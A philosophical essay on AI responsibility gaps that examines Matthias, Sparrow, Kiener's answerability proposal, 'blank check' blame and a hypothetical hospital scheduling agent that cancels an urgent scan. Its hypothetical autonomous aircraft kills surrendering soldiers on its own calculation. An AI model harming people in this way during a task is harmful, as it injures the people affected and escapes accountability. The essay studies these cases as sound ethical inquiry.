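# Can responsibility gaps for AI be closed at will by designers and users?

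## Responsibility gaps and three ways of trying to close them by choice

A responsibility gap occurs when someone should be morally responsible for a harm but nobody is. Philosophers discuss such gaps mostly in connection with artificial intelligence, because people increasingly hand decisions to systems whose makers and users can neither predict nor direct everything the systems do. The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), a short paper about machines that learn. Many later papers discuss whether such gaps exist at all, and fewer discuss what people could do about them. In 2022 the philosopher Maximilian Kiener took up the second question by asking whether somebody could close a gap simply by declaring themselves responsible, much as people bind themselves by making a promise.

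### Why nobody would be responsible

On most accounts, moral responsibility has two conditions. Under the control condition, the person must have had suitable control over what happened. Under the epistemic condition, they must have known, or could have been expected to know, what might happen. Someone shoved into a shop display by a stranger doesn't meet the control condition, and a nurse who gives a drug that the factory mislabelled doesn't meet the epistemic one. Matthias combines these conditions, holding that a responsible agent knows the relevant facts, can freely decide what to do in light of them, and has real alternatives.

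With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets these conditions. Matthias suggests that the manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do in normal use. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. A person who burns down the house while using a candle in the usual way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect that.

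Machines that learn upset this arrangement. A programmer who writes every instruction can read the program, find the mistake and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which nobody can read as a set of rules, so its maker can only feed it test cases and look at the output. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself to the results, adds to the problem if it continues after installation, because the system in use then differs slightly from the one that was tested. Such a system also has to make errors, since it can't discover better options without sometimes trying worse ones. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach their minimum,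 but it can't use that proof to predict or prevent this particular wait.

Users are often no better able to control the machine. A system for diagnosing lung cancer is most useful where there is no senior pathologist, but then nobody can check its diagnoses. A human supervisor also cannot keep up in real time with a controller that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be justly held responsible for them. Society could avoid the problem by giving up such machines, but he does not think that is realistic.

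Matthias's argument depends on how specific the required foresight has to be. The lift's manufacturer could not have foreseen this particular wait, but surely knew that some waits of this kind would occur. Matthias replies in a footnote that knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that any one of them will not err, and so, he thinks, does not help to settle who is responsible. That seems too quick, because people are often responsible for running a risk even though they could not say when or whom it would strike. He also allows that a manufacturer who failed to advertise the dangers might be responsible for selling the lift. The argument is therefore stronger against responsibility for the particular outcome than against responsibility for deploying the system, and it is strongest where deploying the system was entirely reasonable.

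His examples are more than twenty years old, but engineers now describe the same pattern in software built on generative models. According to Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, developers cannot see how the models reach their conclusions, users cannot fully control what the models do, and organisations struggle to trace decisions afterwards. The paper describes a responsibility gap as a mismatch between people's formal responsibility and their actual control.

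The best-known case in this literature is from Sparrow's (2007) *Killer Robots*, in which an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and nobody has given a confused order. The aircraft's system had a reason for the attack, perhaps a calculation that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, but it is unclear whom a court should try when the aircraft does it.

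The programmers may not have been negligent. If they told the military that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, those who deployed it anyway took on that risk. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming them with blaming parents for what their adult children do. That leaves the commanding officer, whom armed forces prefer to hold responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will miss, and is responsible if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow grants that the same is true for a weapon that is merely hard to predict, but denies that it is true for one that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence what it does but don't determine it.

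Matthias thinks unpredictability is enough to create a responsibility gap, but Sparrow's argument requires machines to choose in some fuller sense. Sparrow admits that the sense in which an autonomous weapon "could" attack the wrong target "must remain somewhat mysterious". A reader who doubts that machines choose in this way can accept the comparison with artillery and hold the officer responsible.

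One can imagine a court trying the machine itself, then docking its wages, restraining it or destroying it. Sparrow replies that this would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of human soldiers would still put a moral person at risk. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), sets a weaker condition, that a fit target of blame must at least be capable of being affected by it. Even that is not sufficient, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase. The chapter leaves open whether future machines might feel anything, but treats holding present ones responsible as absurd.

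Sparrow likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them but not mature enough to be responsible themselves. Making the officer responsible by decree would close the gap, but it would sometimes mean punishing the officer for something he or she could not control. He concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer.

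### Absence and demand

Nobody is responsible for many of the bad things that happen, and usually this troubles no one. In Matthias's example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society spreads the cost through taxes or insurance. A responsibility gap therefore exists only when nobody is responsible for a harm and something about the harm demands a responsible person.

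Sparrow argues that someone must be responsible for the decision to kill people in war, because killing them without this treats them like vermin. Their relatives are also entitled to know who killed them and why. Responsibility matters in practice as well, since courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify anyone who is responsible for them. Sparrow accepts that wars contain accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that would make this the normal result.

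Outside war the demand is harder to define. Matthias does not really explain why an executive's missed meeting should call for a responsible person if the loss of a Mars vehicle does not. He is more persuasive about a patient who is wrongly diagnosed with cancer and suffers distress and expense as a result. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes the demand as a spontaneous tendency to punish, for which there is no suitable target. But people also get angry at the weather when it rains on a wedding, and their anger does not create a responsibility gap. The demand must get its force from something that the harmed person can claim from others, beyond the anger itself.

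The same chapter separates gaps from two situations that resemble them. Someone who steps in chewing gum will probably never learn who dropped it, but whoever did is responsible. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 and nearly 200 people died, the causes included open doors, an unstable ship and the failure of several people to check. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which several people bear some responsibility but it is very hard to work out how much each one bears. Better evidence would help in both situations, but not with a responsibility gap, because there is no responsible person to find.

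### Blame, liability and answerability

"Responsible" has several senses, and a person can be responsible in one sense but not in others. Matthias mentions two at the outset: being able to explain one's intentions when asked, and being a proper object of resentment or praise. He then treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper. The differences between these senses matter a great deal to whether somebody could fill a gap at will.

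A person is blameworthy for something when others may fittingly blame them for it. On the usual view, this requires fault, meaning harmful or wrongful conduct, or a failure to act, without justification or excuse. Liability means being open to blame, to punishment or to a demand for compensation, and someone can be open to one of these without being open to another. In many legal systems, a manufacturer may have to compensate someone injured by a defective product even if nobody at the company was careless, and it would be odd to conclude from this that somebody there deserves blame. Answerability is a moral obligation to explain and justify one's part in a harm to those entitled to ask. A person may have this obligation even if the explanation turns out to be a complete defence. For example, a surgeon may owe a family an explanation of why an operation failed even though she did everything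 right.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps. A culpability gap arises when nobody can legitimately be blamed for a wrong, such as an avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented. They think this is the only gap Matthias described, and they add that bureaucracies and large companies produced it long before machines could learn. A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. For example, a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to give a patient the reasons for the diagnosis. A public accountability gap arises when government decisions move from officials whom citizens can question to programmers, data analysts and private contractors whom they cannot. An active responsibility gap concerns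 future harm, and arises when the people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent it, or lack the ability or motivation to do so. For example, the manager of a technology company may sincerely believe that her products' effects on privacy are not her business.

The doctor may well owe the patient an explanation but have none to give. This is different from a case in which nobody owes the patient anything, and it needs a different remedy. A more transparent system might supply the missing reasons. A declaration by the doctor could not, though it might conceivably create an obligation where there was none.

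### The lorry driver

Philosophers discussed faultless harm long before learning machines became a concern. In his essay "Moral Luck", Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, specifies that the child darts out suddenly and that the driver is sober, attentive and travelling at a safe speed. The driver has caused a death for which he is not morally responsible. Williams nevertheless expected him to feel something like self-reproach, and called this feeling agent-regret.

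A passenger in the cab can regret that the child died, and even that the driver killed the child, but only the driver can regret having done it. His feeling is not guilt, because guilt involves fault. Wojtowicz argues in *The Purity of Agent-Regret* that the driver can be quite sure he drove well and still feel differently from a bystander, though some philosophers suspect that agent-regret always contains a doubt about whether one was careful enough. Wojtowicz also describes a member of a firing squad who believes that the convict deserved to die and yet regrets having killed him. Some firing squads load one rifle with a dummy round, so that each member can hope his own shot was harmless. The practice makes sense only if their own part in the death might trouble them, separately from the death itself.

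Williams also noticed that the people around the driver will rightly tell him it was not his fault, yet would think a little less of him if he agreed at once and drove on in good spirits. So the driver seems to be in a position between culprit and bystander, though it is not obvious what follows from that. Agent-regret is a feeling, and Sussman asks whether it is even a rational one. Feeling it does not make the driver owe the child's parents anything. Still, if he told them that he took responsibility, this would mean something that the same words from a stranger would not.

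### A cancelled scan

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions, to run its scanning schedule. A clinician sees a patient with back pain and weakening legs, suspects pressure on the spinal cord and books an urgent scan. Overnight the agent cancels the booking as a duplicate of an older, routine request. By the time anyone notices, the patient has permanently lost much of the strength in both legs.

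The developer had tested the agent thoroughly and told the hospital how often it made mistakes. The manager who introduced it had first run a trial, in which it lost fewer bookings than the human schedulers, and had arranged for staff to check a sample of its changes every week. The clinician had marked the request as urgent, received a confirmation and had no reason to look again that night. The case is invented, and a real inquiry might well find that someone had taken a shortcut. Assuming that everyone took due care leaves the harder question of what anyone owes the patient when nobody is at fault.

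All three people knew that the agent would sometimes cancel the wrong booking, but none of them could have known that it would cancel this one. Each also had some limited control. The manager could have decided not to use the agent, though judging by the trial, more patients would then have lost their scans. The clinician could have restored the booking if she had known it was gone. None of them is quite like the lorry driver, who was at least steering the lorry himself. The clinician did the opposite of cancelling the scan. The manager is perhaps closer to the driver, having put the agent in charge of the bookings.

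The patient wants to know why this happened and who will explain it. Some philosophers would reply that at least one of the three is already responsible, so there is no gap. If they are wrong, we can ask what anyone could choose to do about the gap.

### By design, by role and by declaration

Closing a gap "at will" could mean that designers prevent it from arising. The developer and the manager could have let the agent propose cancelling an urgent scan but required a named clinician to see the reason and agree before it could cancel. If that clinician then carelessly approved a bad cancellation, there would be somebody to blame. Mao and colleagues take this approach. They hold that at least one person must keep both decisive control over the outcome and an informed understanding of it, and they offer a method for finding where in a planned system nobody would have both. In a small trial,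 experts rated the requirements produced with this method higher on average than those produced with an existing method on six of seven measures of quality. The participants were mostly students and the experts rated only documents, so the trial doesn't show whether people in a working hospital would have more control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour a broader programme called "meaningful human control", which covers organisations as well as machines. It requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that people can trace its conduct to a person who understands it.

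The early papers contain reasons for caution about this. Matthias remarks that if an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the diagnostic machine. Sparrow expects combat to become too fast for human approval, and notes that a pilot who makes the final decision on a strike may still depend entirely on a computer to classify aircraft as hostile. A clinician who has to approve several hundred cancellations a day would be in much the same position.

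An institution might instead assign responsibility to a role. The hospital could decide that the head of imaging answers for whatever the scheduling agent does. Roles already carry duties. A teacher must keep the classroom safe, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that developers of autonomous systems have special duties of foresight whether or not there are responsibility gaps. Assigning responsibility doesn't change the agent, but it gives the patient somebody to turn to, however the head of imaging feels after the accident. The choice is mainly the institution's, though, and Sparrow's worry about the officer applies here too. It would be unjust to punish the head of imaging for a cancellation that nobody could have prevented. Requiring the same person to investigate and explain what happened is a much lighter demand, so whether the assignment is fair depends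 largely on which kind of responsibility the role carries.

Kiener's own question is whether people can become responsible by declaring that they take responsibility. Suppose that the manager is not responsible, but she goes to the patient's bedside and says, "I take responsibility for this." People often use such words to admit a responsibility they already have, or to express sympathy. If the words made her responsible, she would not have to change the system, and no hospital rule would have to name her.

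If the words could do this, the manager would be exercising a normative power, which is the ability to change obligations or permissions by communicating the intention to do so. Promising is the standard example. Someone who promises a friend a lift to the airport owes the lift because the promise communicated an intention to be bound, and the friend can cancel the obligation by releasing the promisor. Consent is another example. A patient who consents to an operation permits the surgeon to do something that would otherwise be an assault. Many other acts change what people owe without exercising a normative power. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window owes a repair because they broke it, whatever they said or intended.

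Normative powers also have limits. One person cannot promise on behalf of an unwilling stranger, or consent to an operation on somebody else's healthy knee. So even though promises bind, it doesn't follow that people can take on every kind of responsibility by saying so. Kiener argues that they can make themselves answerable, and the comparison with promising gives this some initial appeal, because answerability is an obligation. Blameworthiness is not an obligation and seems to depend on what a person did and why, so it is much less clear how an announcement could change it.

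## Accepting blame in advance for what a machine does

Some philosophers think an announcement can make a person blameworthy, provided it comes before the harm. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) accept most of Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons, including that someone must be responsible for what such robots do in war and that neither the programmers nor the robots can be. But they think Sparrow missed the possibility that a person of high enough military or political rank could accept responsibility beforehand for whatever the robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility, because the person accepts it without being able to know what the robots will do.

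Under Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, a president or general accepts blame and punishment for what a robot does in exchange for the prestige of office. The punishment might mean losing rank, paying a fine or going to prison. Nothing else has to connect the officer with what the robot did. Champagne and Tonkens compare this connection to the one between the word "chair" and actual chairs, which exists only because people have agreed on it. They admit that scapegoating works in much the same way, but they think the officer's free and informed consent removes the injustice. If somebody forces the officer to sign the agreement, the person who used force is responsible instead, and if nobody will sign, nobody should deploy the robots. They do not recommend such weapons, and they suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, since widespread refusal might be enough to stop anyone from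 building them.

### Consent and office

Champagne and Tonkens support the idea with two comparisons, one of them with informed consent. A volunteer in a medical trial who understands the risks takes over some of the responsibility for them, and an officer could do the same. But if the volunteer suffers a known side effect despite proper care, she loses only the right to complain that the doctors wronged her. Nobody thinks she deserves blame for the side effect. The risk was also to her own body, whereas the officer signs for harm to enemy soldiers, who have consented to nothing. So the comparison shows that people can give up their own complaints, but not that they can acquire guilt for an injury to somebody else.

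The other comparison is with taking on a role. A ship's captain accepts blame for what her officers do, even if nobody can trace a causal chain from her to their conduct. Champagne and Tonkens add that the Canadian armed forces assign responsibility in this way, and that the Nuremberg trials treated commanders as partly responsible for their troops. This comparison is closer, because people do accept such terms when they take a job. Still, a captain trains and disciplines her officers, and the legal doctrine of command responsibility generally applies to commanders who knew or should have known about crimes and failed to prevent or punish them, so they are at fault themselves. A better match for the blank check would be a captain who did everything right but lost her command because of a junior officer's blunder. Many people would say she bore the consequences without deserving the blame.

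### Blame without fault

Kiener's first objection starts from the purpose of the blank check, which is to supply a responsible person when nobody is at fault. If the commander had been careless, there would be no gap to close. But Kiener holds that blame fits only people who are at fault, and that a declaration cannot put anyone at fault because fault depends on the person's conduct. So signing does not make a faultless commander blameworthy, and a commander who is at fault is blameworthy whether or not she signed.

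The argument depends mostly on the premise that blame requires fault. Philosophers disagree about whether blame is a negative moral judgement, an emotion such as resentment or anger, or something else. T. M. Scanlon thinks that to blame someone is to change one's relationship with them because they have damaged it, for example by no longer treating them as a friend. Kiener argues that blame requires fault on all these accounts, because otherwise nothing would distinguish blaming the commander from being sad about the deaths or disappointed with the mission. This is fairly persuasive, since the accounts have little else in common.

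Taking a risk is not in itself a fault. Using the weapon may have been the commander's best option, which would justify her, or she may have been unaware of something important through no fault of her own, which would excuse her. She would then be like Williams's lorry driver. Kiener extends the argument to punishment, because a criminal conviction condemns the offender and the sentence expresses that condemnation.

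A defender of the blank check could reply that the commander agreed to all this and so has no grounds for complaint, which may be true, but her agreement does not make the blame accurate. If a man agrees that his colleagues may call him a thief whenever the petty cash goes missing, he may lose the right to object, but the accusation is still false if he didn't take the money.

### A compulsory check or an optional one

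Criminal law sometimes allows courts to convict people without proof of fault, which is called strict liability. Champagne and Tonkens might give up moral blame and defend the blank check as strict criminal liability that commanders impose on themselves. Kiener thinks strict liability is unsuitable here for three reasons. It usually covers minor regulatory offences, but killing surrendering soldiers is a war crime. It normally places the burdens of a dangerous activity on those who gain most from it, but a commander uses the weapons to protect soldiers and serve her country. Finally, most strict liability offences carry little stigma, unlike a conviction for killing innocent people.

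All three reflect the worry that strict liability would heavily burden people who have no real say in whether they bear it. Letting people accept or refuse liability might remove that worry, but Kiener argues that it leads to a second dilemma. If acceptance is a "nonnegotiable condition" of high office, as Champagne and Tonkens hold, a commander chooses only once, when she takes the post, without knowing what the weapons will do. From then on she is under ordinary strict liability. If she may instead accept or refuse on each occasion, she has real control, but the gap stays open whenever she refuses.

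Champagne and Tonkens can answer Kiener's dilemma, because they say that nobody should deploy the robots if nobody will sign. An army could let the commander refuse as often as she liked, as long as the weapon stayed off whenever she did. The weapon would then cause no harm for which nobody had accepted blame, so there would be no gap. The commander would still not know what she was signing for, and she would hardly be free to refuse if her own soldiers were likely to die without the weapon. But she would have much more control than Kiener's dilemma allows. Even so, this answer defends only a rule about whom to punish. A legislature could adopt the rule, but courts applying it would sometimes punish commanders who had done nothing wrong, so the first dilemma would remain.

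### Five ways of finding someone to blame

Ten years after their original proposal, Champagne and Tonkens replied to Kiener in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (2023). They extended the blank check to all autonomous robots, and whoever switches the robot on now signs it. They begin with two stories. In one, a robot kills people and a mob blames you, although you had nothing to do with it. In the other, you switched the robot on after publicly agreeing to answer for anything it did. Blaming you seems far more reasonable in the second story.

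However, the stories differ in two ways, because in the second you both switched on the robot and made a declaration. Testing whether the declaration matters would require a third story, in which you switch on the robot without declaring anything. Most people would probably blame you at least as much in that case, and perhaps more. If so, the declaration is not what makes the blame seem reasonable.

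The paper then compares five responses to harm by robots. Four of them differ in whether a person volunteers for blame or others choose them, and whether this happens before or after the harm. Someone who volunteers beforehand writes a blank check, and someone who volunteers afterwards is a martyr. Choosing an unwilling person beforehand is framing, and choosing one afterwards is scapegoating. The fifth response, which Champagne and Tonkens call pretense, is to blame the robot itself and act as if it cared.

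Champagne and Tonkens compare pretense to an execution at Falaise in France in 1386, when the authorities dressed a pig in a man's clothes and hanged it for harming infants. The spectators may have been satisfied, but Champagne and Tonkens see only mock justice if the pig's owner goes unpunished. Framing and scapegoating are unjust because there is no reason to blame the chosen person rather than someone else. An employer who makes answering for a robot part of a job is not framing anyone, provided the employee accepted the job on those terms. Martyrs do consent, but Champagne and Tonkens think a just community should turn them away, as it would turn away a film star who asked to go to prison for the genocide in Darfur. The community also can't rely on a martyr to come forward after every accident.

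They place Kiener's own proposal among the martyrs, but it fits poorly there. He wants people to take on an obligation to explain, not a prison sentence, and he limits this to people who helped to develop or use the system, whereas the film star had no part in Darfur. The comparison works better to show that the blank check is the fairest of the five ways of choosing whom to blame. But choosing someone fairly does not make them guilty. A lottery among willing people would be fairer than a lottery among everyone, but its loser would be just as innocent.

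### Is indirect fault a kind of fault?

Champagne and Tonkens know that most philosophers think blame requires fault. They reply that "consensually-accepted indirect fault" is enough, especially when no other kind is available. They explain this in terms of causes, recklessness and promising, which need separate treatment.

The causal explanation is that nobody may switch the robot on until someone vouches for it, so without the signature the deaths would not have happened. Champagne and Tonkens treat Kiener's objection as a demand for a causal connection between the person and the harm, and they answer it by accepting a looser connection than usual. But Kiener asked for fault, and even a close causal connection does not establish that. The lorry driver directly caused the child's death, yet he is not at fault. The looser connection also includes too many people. As Champagne and Tonkens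 acknowledge, financiers and engineers were necessary too, and the person at the switch was only the last to contribute.

Champagne and Tonkens discuss a parent who hires a neighbour as a babysitter after the neighbour has promised to be good. The neighbour then kills the child. The child would not have died without the hiring, but nobody takes the parent to court for murder. They explain that the neighbour, unlike a robot, can suffer punishment. But if the neighbour died the same night, nobody would be left to punish and the parent would still not be a murderer, so the lack of anyone else to blame cannot put a person at fault.

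Recklessness is at least a real kind of fault. The person who switches on an autonomous robot knows that it might do harm, but not whether it will. Champagne and Tonkens call this a known unknown and argue that it allows us to speak of negligence and undue risk. This is sometimes true, as in a case they mention, the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car hit in 2018 while the person behind the wheel was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged that person with negligent homicide without needing a signed declaration. In other cases, the person who signs has tested the robot thoroughly and has good reason to expect it to behave safely. Champagne and Tonkens expect most signatories to be like this, and it would be wrong to call them reckless.

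The paper's most interesting explanation is that someone who writes a blank check promises a good outcome and doesn't just hope for one. People can guarantee things they do not control, and if the guarantee fails, they owe something even though they did nothing wrong. In one of the paper's examples, parents vouch for a grown child's mortgage. If the child stops paying, the parents owe the bank money, but the bank has no reason to think badly of them. A blank check of this kind could create a duty to pay compensation, and Kiener's first dilemma would not apply to it. Champagne and Tonkens consider settling for compensation but think it would leave out justice, because they want somebody to blame and punish, which a guarantee does not provide.

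The reply to the first dilemma therefore changes the subject. A causal contribution is not a fault, and neither is a guarantee. Recklessness is a fault, but it comes from deploying the robot carelessly, not from signing. The paper's vocabulary makes this harder to see. Its title refers to answerability, but its authors sometimes discuss answering for a harm and sometimes taking the blame for it. They do say that a person who has made themselves answerable is not automatically blameworthy, but their only reason is that the robot may never do anything bad. If they meant only an obligation to explain, they would disagree with Kiener about little except when that obligation arises.

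### The moral gambit

In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a stricter version, which they call the moral gambit. They object that the blank check assigns responsibility by rank, which makes it responsibility in name only. In a moral gambit, the people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon voluntarily accept responsibility, as individuals, for effects that nobody could predict. They must fully understand how unpredictable the weapon is, and those who deploy it must be free not to. As Chomanski (2023) sets out in *A Moral Bind*, the gambit also requires the armed forces to use systems whose workings people can understand, give decision-makers the knowledge they need, justify each use as necessary, and provide for audits and for redress after mistakes.

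Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for weapons used for non-lethal purposes, such as disabling equipment. With lethal weapons, the person taking the gambit would be betting with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack. Soldiers may accept that the enemy can kill them, but not that they may die because a machine did something nobody intended. This restriction rules out the gambit for Sparrow's aircraft, the case that led Champagne and Tonkens to propose the blank check.

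Within these limits, the gambit is better informed and more voluntary than the blank check, but Kiener's first dilemma still applies to it. Taddeo and Blanchard want the person to accept blame as an assessment of her own moral character. But if two officers deploy the same system after the same tests and with equally good reasons, it may work perfectly for one and injure several bystanders for the other. Both officers were equally careful, so the accident is no evidence about the unlucky one's character, even if she agreed to the gambit.

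### The start button

*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) makes a more recent argument that doesn't depend on a declaration. It describes a fully automated car factory where a person must press a button to start each production cycle. Normally the robots build the car as designed, and the person who pressed the button is responsible for it. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts and produce a car that nobody designed. Calderonio argues that even then the robots have not really acted, because they cannot start until someone presses the button and cannot refuse once someone has. A person, by contrast, can hear the alarm clock and stay in bed. Adding code that made the robots ignore some commands at random would make no difference, because they would still be carrying out the programmer's wishes.

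Calderonio applies this to Sparrow's commander. She meets the control condition because she could have left the weapon switched off, and the epistemic condition because she could foresee that an autonomous weapon might make mistakes. Others can therefore blame her. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from the US defence studies centre DKI APCSS, applies similar reasoning to institutions. It traces any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent institutional choice rather than to the technology.

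If Calderonio is right that machines do not act, Sparrow loses a premise, since his argument depends on weapons that really choose their targets. But deciding whether a machine runs is different from controlling what it does. Calderonio concedes that making the person at the button entirely responsible for the improvised car "may be too much", and that the argument might narrow the responsibility gap without closing it. The lorry driver also met both of Calderonio's conditions, since he chose to start his engine and knew that lorries sometimes kill people, yet he was not at fault. If an institution's choice to use AI is negligent, somebody is to blame, but the choice may instead be deliberate and entirely reasonable. The start button helps to identify who decided to run the machine, but whether that person deserves blame depends on how good the decision was.

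### Whether the threat of blame would work

Champagne and Tonkens also defend the blank check as a deterrent. People who expect punishment if a robot does harm will test it for longer, and may decide not to switch it on. Finding a martyr or scapegoat after the harm is too late to have this effect, and blaming the robot deters nobody. This argument could withstand Kiener's first dilemma, because a threat of punishment can change people's behaviour even if they do not deserve the punishment. But the argument depends on somebody carrying out the threat.

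Chomanski doubts that armed forces would punish people who had accepted blame in advance. He writes about the moral gambit, but thinks the blank check raises similar problems. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other people, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake. Two senior commanders recommended punishing no one, and the defence secretary agreed. Chomanski thinks this is typical. In American military justice, commanders decide whether a case goes to trial, and they have little reason to pursue one that might cast doubt on their own judgement.

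Chomanski expects that a real threat would cause the opposite problem, excessive caution. He cites an official at the US Food and Drug Administration whose team was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The official's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. People rarely blame a regulator for patients who die waiting for a drug. He finds a similar pattern among United Nations peacekeepers. Since the Srebrenica massacre, most missions have had permission to use lethal force to protect civilians but have hardly ever used it, partly because peacekeepers fear penalties for acting more than for failing to act.

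None of these people had agreed in advance to take the blame for whatever a machine did, so the cases are evidence only of how existing institutions handle blame. Still, they suggest that the effect of such an agreement would depend heavily on the institution, and that more fear would not always mean fewer deaths. Champagne and Tonkens reply that people who will not vouch for an autonomous robot can use a simpler one that stays under human control. That is reassuring only where the simpler robot does the job about as well.

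### The manager's signature

Suppose that before the scheduling agent went into service, the hospital had required its manager to sign a "blank check", a form accepting blame in advance for whatever the agent did. When the agent cancels the urgent scan, the form doesn't make her conduct any more or less careful. If she had skipped the trial, the patient could have blamed her without the form. Since she didn't skip it, the form identifies a person for the patient to blame but not anything she did wrong. If the hospital dismissed her, it would be punishing her for a decision that saved other patients' scans.

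Calderonio's argument also makes the manager responsible, since she put the agent into service, but it may make the clinician responsible as well. Calderonio treats the destination that a passenger gives a self-driving car as a start button, and the clinician's urgent request may have started the agent's search for duplicates in the same way. It would be absurd to blame the clinician for ordering a scan that the patient needed.

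The manager might also have refused to sign. More patients would then have lost their scans, but nobody would have blamed her for it. She might have been more willing to sign a form that committed her only to finding out what went wrong and explaining it to the patient. She could have kept that commitment even if she had done nothing to deserve blame.

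## Making oneself answerable by declaration

Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, offers a commitment of this second kind in place of the blank check. He grants for the sake of argument that some AI systems create responsibility gaps, but claims that people involved in a harm can make themselves answerable for it by communicating the intention to do so, before or after the harm. In formal settings they would have to say so explicitly, but elsewhere an apology might be enough.

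Answerability can bring obligations beyond explaining, such as apologising, checking how the harmed person is getting on and taking precautions against a repetition. Some philosophers use the word more strictly. David Shoemaker thinks people are answerable only for what reflects the quality of their judgement, which would exclude a manager who judged well. Kiener follows the legal philosopher Antony Duff in dropping this requirement, as he must, because a declaration cannot change how well someone judged in the past.

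### The argument in steps

The argument has six steps:

1. Some AI systems cause harm for which nobody is answerable, although people developed and used them.
2. Harmed people have an interest in somebody owing them an answer, and in deciding whether that person must give it. Kiener calls this an answerability interest.
3. Where there is a gap, only a power to make oneself answerable could satisfy this interest.
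4. The people involved in the harm have an interest of their own in being able to satisfy it.
5. The power to promise exists because it serves a similar pair of interests, one belonging to the person who receives a promise and the other to the person who makes it.
6. So the people involved in the harm have a power to make themselves answerable for it.

Kiener assumes the first step without defending it. The second and fourth are claims about what is good for people, and many readers will find them plausible. The move from the fifth step to the sixth is harder to assess because it depends on what promises are for.

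### What promises are for

Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, argues that promises must have some purpose beyond the one commonly given, which is to provide reliable information about what people will do. Suppose you are organising a coach to an anti-war demonstration on Saturday. On Friday I tell you that I will very probably come, but that I want to read Saturday's newspapers first. You can sensibly keep me a seat. If the papers unexpectedly convince me that the war is justified, I should warn you, but I don't have to go on the march. If I had promised to come, a warning would not be enough, even if the promise had made you no more confident that I would be there.

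A prediction can even be more reliable than a promise. In another of Owens's examples, you will enjoy a party only if I stay away, and I tell you that my doctor expects a vaccine to keep me in bed for two days. If the doctor is wrong, I am still free to go, perhaps after warning you. A promise to stay away could have obliged me to do so, even though the medical facts were a better guarantee than my intentions. People can also say that they have firmly decided to do something but are not promising to do it, which gives the listener equally good information without creating an obligation.

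Owens concludes that people want promises to give them the right to decide what somebody else must do, as well as information. He calls this an authority interest. If I promise you a lift home and then learn that the walk would do you good, it is up to you whether I still have to drive you. I might have been willing to drive you but reluctant to promise, because I dislike being in your power. You might even be more likely to get home if you didn't ask for a promise, since I could come to resent having made one. So having authority over what I do is different from being able to predict it.

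This explains why the recipient of a promise can release the promisor, why a promise takes effect only if the recipient accepts it, and why nobody can promise by accident. The promisor gives up some authority over his or her own life, and can do so only by exercising that authority. By contrast, someone can owe a neighbour for a broken window without choosing to.

Taylor (2013) reviews *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, the book in which Owens developed the theory. As Taylor explains it, the person who receives a promise has an interest in its being wrong to break the promise, separate from any interest in what was promised. A broken promise can therefore wrong someone without harming them. Bennett (2015), also reviewing the book, gives its example of what Owens calls a bare wronging. An anthropologist promises not to photograph a man who fears that a picture would take his soul, but photographs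 him while he sleeps, and nobody ever finds out.

### From authority to answerability

Kiener thinks harmed people have a similar interest in what others owe them. They want an explanation, and they want somebody to owe it to them. If nobody does, the injury looks like bad luck, or like property damage for an insurer to process. They also want to be able to insist on the explanation or waive it, because this gives them a part in what happens after the harm.

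Suppose the hospital manager explains everything about the cancelled scan to the patient, kindly and in detail, but makes it clear that she is doing a favour and could stop at any time. The patient gets the same facts as from a manager who owes the explanation. But if she stops returning calls, the patient can only be disappointed, whereas a manager who owed the explanation would wrong the patient by doing so. Many patients would care about this difference, though perhaps less than they care about the facts.

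The argument also appeals to the manager's interests. Owens holds that people have an interest in being able to give others what they need, and so in being able to give them authority through promises. Kiener says the same of answerability, because someone who was involved in a harm may be uniquely able to comfort the victim. By taking on a burden to do so, that person can act generously and form a valuable relationship.

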